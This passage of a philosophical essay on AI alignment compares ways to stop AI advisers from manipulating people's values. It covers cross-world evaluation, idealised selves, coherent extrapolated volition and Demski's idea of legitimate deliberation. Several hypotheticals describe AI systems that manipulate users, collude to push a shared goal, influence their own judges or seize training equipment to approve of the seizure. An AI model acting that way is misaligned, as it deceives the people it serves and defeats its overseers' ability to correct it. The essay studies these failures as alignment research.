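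Wei Dai was more worried about philosophical conversations where neither Daniel nor his AI can detect the error. Christiano accepted that an AI that can't see the discarded drafts might be unable to tell a manipulated conclusion from one that good reasoning would also have favoured. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on things that other people know but Daniel and his AI don't, or when Daniel wants to defer to a process that involves other people. Moral questions often seem to be like this, since most people work them out partly by talking to others.

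Several manipulators might also push the same way. Commenting on the appendix, Wei Dai asked what would happen if most unaligned AI systems agreed to promote one merged goal, so that most of the advertisements Daniel might see served it. He added that a filter based on rarity would give them an extra reason to make such a deal. Christiano agreed that many manipulators could want the same thing. Even two would cause trouble if the AI varied the choices of only one, because whenever that one failed the other would succeed. He would vary all their decisions together, which he didn't think was much harder than varying one manipulator's decisions, though he called even that tough.

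Suppose two marketers each have ten advertisements, and one advertisement in each set would make Daniel love paperclips. If the AI varies only the first marketer's choice while the second marketer shows the advertisement that works, Daniel loves paperclips in all ten cases. If the AI varies both choices, Daniel is unconverted in 81 of the 100 combinations.

With six such marketers, he is unconverted in only 53% of the combinations, and the paperclip outcome narrowly wins with the scores in the table. If only one advertisement in 1,000 worked, the same result would take more than 600 marketers. These figures count every combination equally and assume that one working advertisement is enough to convert him, but they show that the defence weakens as there are more manipulators and as manipulation gets easier.

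### Good arguments and ordinary air

Wei Dai also asked why the method wouldn't filter out good arguments for changing one's values. A friend might tell Daniel something that rightly changes what he cares about. If most of the other Daniels never had that conversation, they might vote against the result just as they voted against the paperclips.

Christiano replied that, if all goes well, the method would filter out anything in the environment that significantly changes someone's values, unless they specifically want it. Food gets through the filter because people specifically want to work out what to eat. Daniel can also have preferences about which arguments he hears. But if he can't decide, or even define, whether his friend is helping or manipulating him, the averaging won't answer that question for him. Christiano mentioned other options, such as reflecting separately until people are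 wise enough to know who is safe to talk to, dealing only with people they trust, or committing early not to use powerful AI advisers. Wei Dai said he had expected something more ambitious from the appendix.

Still, the method may handle information better than this exchange suggests. Suppose one possible Maya never heard how much of a salesperson's income depends on commission. When she judges the career change, she can ask the AI about pay and learn what the other Maya knew. If Maya left teaching because of the facts, selves who never left should be able to see why once they learn those facts.

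Ruth's case is different because she came to care less about her pupils. Her other selves could learn every fact she learned, along with the accounts her AI left out, and still care about the pupils as much as before. They would probably vote against what happened to her. Cross-world evaluation therefore seems to distinguish the two teachers' cases without anyone first deciding which changes were in factual beliefs and which were in basic values.

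Asking the selves who were not influenced is less reliable when a change of values is both rare and right. For example, a man who grows up among slave owners in 1800 might take a journey, get to know a woman who has escaped from slavery, and come to see slavery as an abomination. In nearly every other version of his life he never takes the journey, and he supports slavery until he dies, so those other selves would outvote him.

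A defender of the rule could reply that it refers to long-term selves at the end of a chain of delegates, who have had much longer to think and can get honest answers about what enslaved people's lives were like. They might all come to agree with him, and then his view would no longer be rare. On this reading, cross-world evaluation counts against a conclusion only if the conclusion still depends on luck after very long reflection. This version of the rule is much more attractive, but nobody knows how many of our moral views would pass it.

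Christiano and colleagues raise another case in which the majority is wrong. Suppose people reason well only in air of a certain composition and pressure, and a slight change makes them go mad so slowly that no outside observer can tell. An AI that averaged over many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them and that ordinary air is the exception. It might conclude that going mad is the correct result of careful thought. The procedure can't distinguish rare conditions that an attacker arranged from those that human reasoning needs.

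They would therefore treat the average only as a presumption. It could be overturned by an argument that some situation most resembles the environment people are adapted to, and so is most likely to turn out well. They would not accept the argument that a situation would have happened by default, because the default may include manipulation by others. An AI that was unsure could shield people from some changes, or agree with other AI systems to change things slowly. They regard all this as a general problem of rapid technological change and not, for now, as part of AI alignment.

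That seems reasonable for air, where there is no opponent to outwit and the past is a good guide. I'm less sure about schooling. Most of the ways a child could spend ten years wouldn't teach her to read, and most people in history couldn't read, so the average and the resemblance to the past both favour the self who can't. Most of us would rather be judged by the self who can read, because we think reading improves people's thinking, but we can't get that opinion from the average or from history.

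### Losing the deciding vote

The commenter who restated the rule notes that, oddly, a person may seem less empowered from their own point of view under cross-world evaluation. Same-world evaluation lets the AI act only if the resulting self will like what it did, whereas under cross-world evaluation the selves the person would have become in other worlds can override that self's disapproval.

Suppose the paperclip advertisement gets past Daniel's AI, and five years later he asks the AI to help him build a factory. If the AI considers only the future selves who could develop from Daniel as he is now, nearly all of them love paperclips, so it helps. If it considers all the selves who could have developed from Daniel before the advertisement, nearly all of them hate the idea, so it refuses. Starting from before the advertisement protects what Daniel valued then, but it means overruling what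 he wants now.

Another commenter under Byrnes's essay argues for the earlier starting point, before the paths a person's values might take have separated. On this view, combining the values from all those paths keeps the result from depending on which path happened to occur. The AI's influence on a possible future is counsel to the extent that the combined values represent that future, and manipulation if they are sufficiently alien to it. By that test, Daniel has grounds to complain about the refusal. But the combined values also determine which futures are legitimate, and they might exclude his, in which case the selves who excluded him would also judge his complaint.

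The first commenter thinks the loss of control is partly an illusion. An AI that can predict how Daniel will respond to everything it might do is already shaping his choices, so it is misleading to call him empowered because he "chooses" what it does. It would be better to call him empowered if he would like what the AI does fairly robustly, both as he comes to understand more and in worlds where it had acted differently.

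People sometimes accept a similar loss of control in ordinary life. A woman who gives her car keys to a friend before a party may demand them back at midnight, and the friend is right to refuse. The next morning she will probably be grateful. Daniel's position is worse because he may never come to agree that the AI was right. He is also sober when the AI refuses, certain of what he wants, and well informed about everything he knows to ask.

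## Appealing to a single idealised self instead of a chain

Daniel's AI refuses to build the paperclip factory because many other Daniels would object to it. An older approach appeals to only one other Daniel, his idealised self, who is a hypothetical version of him with more knowledge, more time and better reasoning. On this approach, whatever that self would want for Daniel is good for him, and an influence on him is acceptable when it moves him towards that good.

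The idealised self's verdict, unlike a chain's, doesn't depend on thousands of successive choices going right, so small daily errors can't build up. The AI also can't corrupt the judge, provided the definition starts from Daniel as he was before the AI did anything. Making him easier to please next year wouldn't change what a well-informed version of this year's Daniel would want for him.

*Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, illustrates the second advantage. Suppose an AI's owner says "friendly" whenever she approves of something. An AI rewarded for hearing the word has a reason to trick her into saying it. An AI that treats the word as evidence of a further standard, such as what her idealised self would want, gains nothing from the trick, because tricking her makes her words less reliable evidence. One reader of the notes doubted that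 training could reliably produce the second AI, since both AIs would fit the same training examples.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton gave the approach its best-known form in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk is hard to digest and will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest, whatever he craves.

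The standard is what the informed self would want the actual self to want, which can differ from what the informed self wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus already knows everything in the guidebook and has no use for it, but he might well want Lonnie to buy one. Michael Smith, who defends a related account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), has illustrated the difference with a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. The actual player is so angry that he would hit the winner if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court rather than copy what the rational player would do.

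In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he took to be imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire his drug without valuing it, because he wishes he didn't want it.

Lewis and Smith disagree about what follows if people, once idealised, would want different things. Lewis accepts that values might then be relative to a group of people. Smith thinks that when we talk about reasons, we assume that fully rational people would converge on the same desires, and that if they wouldn't, there are no such reasons. An AI that advises a single person could perhaps ignore this dispute, but one that acts for many people couldn't.

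If we idealise the teachers as they were on the first evening, the approach distinguishes between them just as judging in advance did, because a fully informed Ruth would have refused what her AI had planned. If we idealise them as they are five years later, the result is less clear. A fully informed Ruth might reject her desire for status when she learned where it came from, or she might not mind because she likes her new life. The approach therefore needs a starting date as much as cross-world evaluation does.

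Railton thought that people often come to want what is really in their interest through trial and error. If Lonnie can't get milk and drinks something else, he may feel better and begin to want it. Trial and error works for thirst because the wrong drink makes him feel worse, but it wouldn't have shown Ruth that anything was wrong, because she felt fine.

An AI can also lead someone to want the right things by unacceptable means. Suppose it shows a smoker a faked scan of his lungs, and he gives up cigarettes. His idealised self probably wants him to stop smoking, but most people would still call the influence manipulation. A defender should therefore ask whether the idealised self would endorse the influence itself, including the lie, as well as its result. Some idealised smokers would object to the faked scan and others would be grateful, which seems reasonable, since actual people differ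 about such things too.

### Whether one person can compare every life

The critics begin with what the idealised self has to know. Maya's idealised self would need to know what 20 more years of teaching would be like for her, as well as 20 years of selling software and every other life open to her. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how anyone could know all this at once. She could read accurate reports on each life, but they may not convey what it is like to live it. If she has to experience the lives instead, knowing about the others would change some of them. Sobel's example is an Amish woman who doesn't know what other ways of life are open to her. Someone who has already lived in New York can't experience her life as she does, because not knowing about the alternatives is part of it.

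Sobel considers letting the idealised self forget each life before starting the next one and then recover all the memories together. She would then experience the Amish life as it would really be. But she still has to compare the lives at the end, and she will do so with a particular temperament and particular tastes. Connie Rosati presses this point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A shy person and a bold one can have very different evenings at the same party. Complete information doesn't determine which temperament the idealised self should have when she compares the lives. If she is shy, she may underrate the lives that suit bold people, and if she is bold, she may do the reverse.

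J. David Velleman found a related problem in Richard Brandt's earlier theory that a person's rational desires are those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Velleman replied that there are many ways to represent the same facts, and that they can move people differently. A patient told that 90% of people survive an operation has the same information as one told that 10% die, yet the two may choose differently. Even if Ruth's AI had told her everything, someone would still have had to choose the words and pictures, and that choice could have affected what she wanted.

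Other critics accept that the idealised self can compare the lives but ask why the actual person should listen to it. Rosati argues that someone's good has to be something she could care about, and a self with all that knowledge may have become too different for her to care about its wishes. Sobel's version of the objection starts from the fact that many people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. An idealised self, who knows and understands vastly more than we do, might feel the same way about living as one of us and conclude that we would be better off dead.

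Railton and Smith have a partial answer, because their idealised selves give advice for the actual person's situation. The adviser has to say what Lonnie should want given that Lonnie will still have his limits. But this works only if the adviser cares about Lonnie in the right way. If we stipulate that the adviser wants whatever is good for Lonnie, the definition is circular, because the adviser's advice was supposed to define what is good for him.

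### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, adapted the idea for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would extrapolate these wishes in the way we want it to, and act on them where they agree.

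In Yudkowsky's opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He wants box A in one sense and box B in another. A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell him, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, or destroy box A with a flamethrower. All of these serve the same extrapolated wish, but they differ greatly in how much of the decision they leave to Fred.

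Most cases are more complicated than finding a diamond. Later accounts of the proposal add more arguments and better self-knowledge to the list of improvements. Someone may want to outlaw green shoes and believe his motive is goodness. If he could see all his emotions, he might find much bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and change his mind. He has to decide which of his feelings to disown, which goes beyond correcting a factual mistake about which box holds the diamond.

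Yudkowsky recognised that an extrapolation could go badly and named some ways to tell. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolation becomes, and "muddle" is how much the resulting wishes contradict themselves. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, and it also depends on whether the steps leading to that result were firm. The chain of delegates can be seen as an attempt to cover a long distance by making every step firm. But the people in the chain make the choice at each step, whereas in Yudkowsky's version the AI carries out the extrapolation.

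The idea remained influential. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommended basing machine ethics on theories of idealised preference, arguing that human values are too complicated to write down directly. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, listed coherent extrapolated volition as a candidate for the best solution but thought it might be very difficult to implement, so he looked for easier substitutes, including an AI that aims at whatever AIs elsewhere in the universe would value.

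### A person defined by mathematics

Yudkowsky's description leaves open what the AI should compute. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to fill the gap with a definition precise enough to write as a program. The construction goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers collect very detailed data about one real person's brain and behaviour.
2. They define a virtual person as the simplest mathematical system that fits the data.
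3. They specify, also in mathematics, a setting in which the virtual person can think for as long as he likes. It gives him enormous computing power and lets him make copies of himself to share the work.
4. When he has finished, he reports what he values. The AI's goal is to do as well as possible by that report.

Nobody has to run this program, which would take an impossibly long time. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post about the proposal, compares the program to a definition of *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. The definition is exact, and a mathematician can estimate *n* without counting the primes. Similarly, the AI would make educated guesses about what the virtual person would say, partly by watching real people and asking them questions.

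Christiano described the result as, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think he had solved the problem. He said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a definite proposal lets people raise specific objections.

One reader worried that the AI might influence the virtual person who judges it, even though the two never meet. With so much computing power, the virtual person might work out what the AI would do under different goals, and the AI could behave in whatever way would lead him to report a goal that is easy to satisfy. Another participant answered that he should not model the AI until he is wise enough to do it safely. That is sensible, but it means that even a hypothetical judge has to guard against the AI he is judging.

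*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* disputes the claim that the method leaves ethics to the virtual person. Its author is less charitable when he is hungry, so perhaps the model should leave hunger out. But knowing what hunger is like may be part of what makes people care about the hungry. A third option is to let the virtual person get hungry but not make decisions until he has eaten. Somebody has to choose among these options before the reflection starts, and the choice could affect centuries of it. The author raises the same objection to choosing how long to run the simulation, and remarks that people have at least been thinking about right and wrong for thousands of years.

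Centuries of isolation might also distort the virtual person's judgment, or a society made of his own copies might develop poisonous politics. If we would call his resulting verdict a mistake, it can't be what we mean by our values. At best it is good evidence about them, gathered under conditions we hope are favourable.

### Why Christiano moved to real futures

In the comments under the ELK report, Wei Dai asked Christiano what was wrong with the 2012 version. Christiano's main concern, which he said Wei Dai had raised at the time, was that an AI might become able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. An AI can learn a lot about factories, markets and people without learning anything about what a mathematical model of a brain would conclude after centuries of thought. If it couldn't work that out, it would be powerful but have very little guidance.

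The newer proposal asks the AI for predictions that it should be good at anyway. Some are easy predictions about people, such as whether someone will think better after eating. Others are predictions about the future that any AI seeking influence would have to make. Narrow elicitation might also get honest answers to such questions, but it doesn't seem to cover mathematical facts far too complicated for people to derive, such as the conclusion of the 2012 program.

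Christiano's other concern, which he described as more minor, was that the 2012 version relies on hypothetical people who live very differently from anyone real and might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In the newer version, the people live in the real world, protected by their AI. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that she was a hypothetical person helping to define the AI's goal. Anyone who realised this might reason quite differently from the real people whose judgement she was supposed to represent.

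Wei Dai wasn't sure that this solved the prediction problem. If each delegate can choose the next one from any possible world, the chain may soon reach somebody in a very unlikely world. An AI needs to understand the futures that will probably happen, but seeking power gives it no reason to become good at predicting people in unlikely ones. Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will exist, ideally indistinguishable from them. Alien delegates scared him because they would be hard to predict and might behave strangely.

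His reply makes the AI's task easier, but today's person may no longer be able to pick the wisest judge from all possible worlds, because the wisest judges may live in worlds that are nothing like ours.

### Many idealised selves

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks which idealised self an AI should predict, even if it could do so perfectly. He had been inclined to think that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of them would value it. In the essay, he explains why he doubts that this view can supply the authoritative standard people hope for.

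Joe Carlsmith asks readers to imagine "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's perfect world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain to the present Joe what is good about it, though he says it is a bit like happiness. The present Joe could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe might be seeing something precious that the present Joe can't see, or he might have turned into an alien with different values.

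We can't settle this by checking whether galaxy Joe has kept Joe's values. That would work for a robot with "maximise paperclips" written in its code, since we could make it cleverer and confirm that the instruction was still there. But people have a tangle of partly conflicting desires and principles, which the idealisation is supposed to make coherent. Until it has done so, there is no definite set of values to compare galaxy Joe's with.

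Smaller changes raise the same question. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his idealised self has read everything, it has read this novel and is an egoist. He can call the novel brainwashing or a better view of life that he hasn't yet had the chance to appreciate, and after reading it he would certainly say the second.

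Carlsmith considers testing an AI's influence by asking whether the same method could have persuaded the person of anything at all. If a speaker can make an audience believe whatever he likes, his success is weak evidence for his message. But the way people come to love their home towns and families fails this test, since the same process would have attached them to other towns and families, and most of us don't regard that as manipulation. The novel, on the other hand, passes the test, because it works only for egoism.

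So somebody has to choose the method of idealisation, and Carlsmith considers three ways to do it. One is to find a method that is best regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Full information is the natural candidate, since it leaves out no facts, and it would stop Lonnie drinking the milk. But many of the cases that make idealisation attractive have little to do with missing facts. A woman who takes sadistic pleasure in a colleague's failures, and wishes she didn't, could learn every fact and still feel both ways. Saying that her idealised self is kind would be our own value judgement.

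We could let her present attitudes decide instead. She wishes she were kinder, so her idealised self is kinder. But the pleasure and the wish are both desires, and it isn't obvious why the wish should take priority just because it is about another desire. People are also conflicted about how to reflect, just as they are about what to want, and their views on how to reflect can be mistaken. Some people would choose to reflect in a way that preserved their current beliefs and shut out all contrary evidence. We would like to tell them that they wouldn't choose this if they were better informed.

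The remaining option, appealing to what people's idealised selves would choose, is circular, because we need to know how to idealise someone before we can ask her idealised self how to do it. Requiring the self that a method produces to approve of the method doesn't help much either. Someone who could brainwash Daniel into loving paperclips could probably also make him believe that the brainwashing had shown him the truth.

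Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we define what is good for someone as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. We could just as well use a hundred copies or a billion years, and add more copies to check the checkers. Carlsmith compares this to a contest to name the largest number. In ordinary life we stop when we run out of time, which does no harm if we only want good advice. But if the result defines what is good for someone, the definition depends on an arbitrary stopping point.

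He allows that it may not matter much, since all the reasonable methods may give nearly the same result. Even if they don't, almost none of his idealised selves would want him to spend his life eating bricks, so they can still show that some choices are mistakes. He ends up treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person may decide to trust to different degrees, and he thinks the person can't leave that decision to them.

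One commenter adds that people have different amounts to lose from a long and unpredictable process of reflection. Someone with no settled view about which lives matter most can risk it, but someone who is already confident would be risking convictions she thinks are worth defending, and might prefer a cautious process that fills in the details. Carlsmith replies that caution may be reasonable for uncertain people too.

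### What changes when each self chooses the next

The chain avoids the sudden jump to galaxy Joe, a mind the size of a galaxy, because each delegate only has to judge someone about a day older. The final delegate may still be just as strange. But galaxy Joe can only tell Joe that he has more information. With the chain, if today's person asks why she should listen to a stranger who likes patterns of light, the AI can take her through the steps that led there, each of which someone in her position was willing to take.

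It also avoids part of Sobel's and Rosati's problem, because no single person has to experience every life. A delegate who compares two versions of tomorrow can use the character she has today. The problem returns in cross-world evaluation, where the AI adds up scores from many Mayas with different temperaments. None of them has a viewpoint from which she could compare all the lives.

Like the second of Carlsmith's options, the chain starts with people's present attitudes, but it gives them less influence. Today's person decides which of tomorrow's possible selves to trust, and that self may use different standards to choose the next. So if Maya now puts too much weight on her first impressions of people, a later Maya can notice and stop. A formula for idealisation that relied on those impressions throughout would not allow this correction.

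This freedom doesn't help someone who doesn't want to learn. A man who never wants to hear an argument against his religion will choose tomorrow's self from among those who haven't heard one, and that self will probably do the same. His chain can go on for 50 years without him learning anything he would rather not know. Railton's approach would give the man's idealised self the arguments anyway. Carlsmith isn't sure that we should force full information on someone who has no interest in it, and the chain avoids doing so. Christiano and colleagues deal with such people mainly by assuming that the people in the chain are basically reasonable.

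The designers of a chain also have to make choices that nobody in it has approved. They decide how long each step lasts, how to combine different selves' verdicts, and which delegate is the final one. The choice of final delegate matters a great deal if delegate 10,000 and delegate 20,000 disagree about what the AI should do today. As with idealised selves, it is an open question whether the verdicts eventually stop changing, and the answer may depend on the order in which people have their experiences.

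Using real futures also has drawbacks. An idealised self can be defined as well fed, safe from advertisers and free to think for a thousand years, but a delegate has only what her world can provide. If there is a war, or her AI loses out to more aggressive competitors, her judgement will suffer and there may be no better delegate to choose. Unlike Lonnie-Plus, she also has a life of her own to protect, which gives her a reason to hide any regret about how it began.

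The difference is greatest for people whose judgement will get worse. A woman with advancing dementia has no reason to trust her later selves over her present one, and every extra day of reflection makes the chain less reliable. Doctors and relatives often ask what such a patient would have wanted if she were well, which is a modest form of idealisation. The chain lets her delegate to someone else, such as her daughter. Christiano would also let people in the chain delegate to a computer process that predicts what hypothetical people would think. She could therefore choose a prediction of her healthy self as her first delegate, but she would have to decide which healthy self to predict while she is still able to.

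## Which future selves, people or AIs can be trusted with the next step

A woman who expects dementia knows that she shouldn't rely on her later judgement. For most people the choice is less obvious, because in a year they will know more about some things and less about others, and somebody may have talked them into something. Anyone who picks a delegate has to decide how much to trust the delegate's later opinion. Philosophers have studied this question since the 1980s, mostly for beliefs about plain facts, where it is easier to see when deference makes sense.

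### The reflection principle

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that rational people should trust their own future opinions. He called the principle Reflection. Michael Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, states it in terms of credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1:

If P(Pnew(H) = r) > 0, then P(H | Pnew(H) = r) = r

P stands for a person's credences now, Pnew for their credences at a later time, and H for any claim. Assuming that tomorrow she will be 90% confident of enjoying a job in software sales, Maya should be 90% confident of it today.

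Maya usually won't know what she is going to think. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* explains that her credence now should then roughly equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she will spend tomorrow with a salesperson. A good day would leave her 90% confident and a bad day 40%, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She should be 65% confident this evening (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4). If she is already 90% confident, she is ignoring the chance of a bad day.

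Van Fraassen argued that people who break the principle can end up accepting bets that are sure to lose them money overall. The simplest version of the principle, which Monton (2002) quotes from Adam Elga, covers someone who is sure what she will think tomorrow. Maya breaks it if she is 60% confident today that she will enjoy the job but certain that she will be 90% confident tomorrow. Today she considers £60 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if she enjoys the job, so she sells one to a bookmaker for £60. Tomorrow she buys an identical ticket for £90. The tickets cancel out, and she has lost £30 whether or not she enjoys the job. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

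Most philosophers reject the principle all the same, because there are many situations in which people obviously shouldn't defer to their later selves:

- Forgetting. Someone who had soup yesterday shouldn't become unsure of it now because she won't remember it in a year.
- Drink, drugs and exhaustion. If a drug will convince her tomorrow that she can fly, she has no reason to believe it today.
- Deception. If she knows that somebody will show her misleading evidence, she can predict that it will persuade her without letting it persuade her in advance.

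Van Fraassen (1995) noted that his critics' examples mostly resembled Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. The bookmaker can profit in these cases too. But a woman who expects to be drunk tomorrow should leave her wallet with a friend rather than adopt now the opinions she expects to have when drunk.

In *Reflections on reflection*, Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock argue that the principle, properly interpreted, is less counterintuitive than it looks. Van Fraassen thought that someone who says "I'm 90% sure" is making a commitment, like a promise, as well as describing her state of mind. It is odd to make a promise while announcing that you won't stand by it, which helps explain the principle's appeal. But a sensible person still wouldn't stand by whatever the sirens made her think.

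Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) keeps the original rule for changes that improve someone's opinions, such as learning, and adds a similar, backward-looking rule for changes that worsen them, such as forgetting. The backward-looking rule seems right for the soup example, since the later self should trust the earlier one. But to apply these rules, people must know which kind of change they are dealing with, and they sometimes can't agree on that even in a precisely described case.

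The best-known example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. On Sunday she gives heads a probability of 1/2. Elga thinks she should give it 1/3 when she wakes. Because she already knows this on Sunday, he takes the case as a counterexample to reflection. Monton replies that van Fraassen can defend the principle by building on his own remarks about forgetting. Sleeping Beauty is neither drunk nor irrational, yet experts still disagree about whether her Sunday self should defer to her Monday self.

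Ruth's case is difficult in a similar way. If someone had told her on the first evening that in five years she would be 95% sure she was right to leave teaching, then under reflection she would have had to be 95% sure at once. But she would have wanted to know how she would reach that opinion. She wouldn't have forgotten anything or been drunk, and every account her AI showed her was true. Her case is closest to deception, but only someone who already has a view about fair persuasion would class it as that.

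### Legitimate changes of mind

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, tries to build a goal for AI around this problem in *Legitimate Deliberation*. He first extends reflection from future selves to other people. Alice endorses Bob's opinion if she expects she would adopt it once she learned what it was. (In the formula, Bob's credence takes the place of Pnew.) She may endorse his opinions on everything or on only one question. She can also endorse his estimates of how good something would be, and she endorses his decisions if she would choose the option he thinks best.

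In a comment under *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Demski describes a novice watching a chess grandmaster. The novice can't predict the next move, but she would copy it if she were playing the same game. Today's person should feel roughly the same way about a good delegate, willing to accept the delegate's decision without knowing in advance what it will be.

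Trust is harder to justify for values than for beliefs, even though the same definition covers both. We have reason to think the grandmaster and tomorrow's Maya know better, because the grandmaster wins games and Maya will have met a salesperson. It is harder to say what Ruth, five years later, knows about the worth of teaching. She has learned what selling is like, but caring less about her pupils doesn't mean she has learned anything about them. If a later self merely wants something else, the earlier one has no obvious reason to defer to it.

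Demski also doubts that an AI should look for whatever people would endorse most. An AI that searched widely enough would probably find an option that wins endorsement by exploiting some mistake in how people judge. He suggests it could at least "quantilize", or choose at random from a set of high-scoring options instead of taking the top one. The ELK report, in a footnote about adverse selection, recommends spreading the choice of delegates for much the same reason.

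Demski uses "legitimacy" to mean the ideal that people should endorse, as opposed to what they happen to endorse. He explains why an AI needs the distinction by imagining one that obeys reflection perfectly while people retrain it from time to time. If it can predict on Tuesday that its trainers will conclude on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it already accepts that conclusion and shuts down. Demski compares this to a phone call from the future, because people's later corrections take effect before the harm is done.

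But the same AI might manipulate its trainers into approving of the manipulation, because it would predict their approval and accept it in advance. Or it might take control of the training equipment and use it to teach itself that taking control was correct. Demski thinks this happens because the AI treats all feedback as legitimate, however it came about. He wants an AI to trust its future beliefs selectively and disregard the conclusions it would reach in futures where something had corrupted the feedback.

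This is why he regards legitimacy as a feature of the whole process, including the people who do the training, which one cannot find by inspecting the conclusion. Five years on, Maya and Ruth both believe they were right to move, and they differ only in how they came to believe it. In terms of the chain, a change of mind is legitimate when the person would defer in advance to the process that produces it.

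Demski doesn't expect a short definition of such processes. He lists dozens of features that might count in favour of a piece of reasoning, such as having few assumptions, surviving serious attempts to disprove it, covering many hypotheses, or coming out of a fair trial or a democratic vote. None of them is sufficient. For example, one feature is that many people find the reasoning convincing when they hear it, and the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would have done well by that measure. A better test for Ruth's case, also on his list, is whether somebody aimed the reasoning at a particular conclusion. Her AI did, because its owner earned a fee if she moved.

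Because the list is long and uncertain, AIs would have to keep learning what legitimacy involves by working with people. Demski hopes for what he calls a basin of attraction, in which an AI that starts with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy helps people correct whatever is wrong with that idea. He accepts that this may fail, because an AI that avoids many methods of manipulating people but misses a few could still cause a catastrophe.

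One reader doubted that legitimate reasoning would converge, because people have several conflicting ideas of what makes reasoning legitimate. These ideas could lead people to different end states, with each group rejecting the other's. For example, a devout woman might think that a change of mind is legitimate only if it came through prayer and the advice of her elders, while her sister trusts only what she has worked out alone. Each could follow her own rule perfectly and see the other's conclusions as corrupted. The reader advised applying the ideas people already have, one step at a time, without demanding guarantees.

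Demski concedes much of this in his 2026 comment. He writes that "legitimate" and "illegitimate" are convenient names for changes of opinion that do and don't respect reflection, and that what makes a change one or the other "is still a big question". He still thinks legitimacy is a more useful concept than manipulation for approaching the problem. It does direct attention to how an opinion arose, but an engineer still wouldn't know what to build.

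### Predicting a slow process that people trust

In the same comment, Demski proposes training an AI to predict where a person's slow, trusted way of revising their opinions will end up. People often have such a process and don't trust the AI, which is faster, but the AI may be reliable on problems where it gets good feedback.

For example, 12 people might spend three months studying whether their town should move away from a flooding river, with time to read, argue and visit other towns. The AI would see their opinions after the first afternoon and predict what they would think at the end. After enough such panels, the town could ask the AI for predictions on questions that no panel has time to study. Demski counts it as an advantage of the method that the trainers would need only a record of what people thought and how it changed, and wouldn't have to know the right answer themselves.

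Demski also thinks this would give the AI a reason not to interfere with its overseers. If it expects their feedback to be legitimate, it gains nothing by blocking a correction it has already predicted, and a correction it hasn't predicted gives it useful information. The danger is that the AI might judge the feedback illegitimate. It might be right, or it might be mistaken and ignore people who are reasoning well. Demski says the training has gone wrong in either case.

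The proposal resembles the chain of delegates, where an AI also predicts what people would conclude after a long time. The proposal's predictions are easier to check because a three-month panel finishes, unlike a 50-year chain. But these checks provide little evidence about longer predictions, since an AI could forecast three-month panels very well and still be wrong about people who have thought for decades.

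The panel also has to be free of the AI's influence. If the members ask the AI for advice during their three months, it can make its forecast come true by steering them. The town could forbid them to ask, but then the AI would learn to predict how people think without AI advisers, even though the later delegates in a chain would have such advisers.

### Trusting someone with everything, or with one thing

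Demski's Alice can endorse Bob about everything or about a single question, and this difference may matter more in practice than how reliable Bob is. Dorst and colleagues studied endorsement about everything in *Deference Done Better* (2021). Herrmann, Qian and colleagues use their result in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), then examine what happens when the agent wants something different.

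They consider a person who could let an agent choose for her but is unsure what the agent believes. She "values" the agent if, for every set of options she might face, she expects to do at least as well by letting it choose as by taking any one option herself. She "totally trusts" it if the following holds for every quantity X and every threshold t:

E(X | the agent expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

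E is what she expects. If she totally trusts the agent and learns that it expects a deal to bring in at least £50, she must expect at least £50 too. Dorst and colleagues proved that when she and the agent want the same things, she values the agent if and only if she totally trusts it. So to hand over every possible decision, she has to defer to the agent in this way about every quantity.

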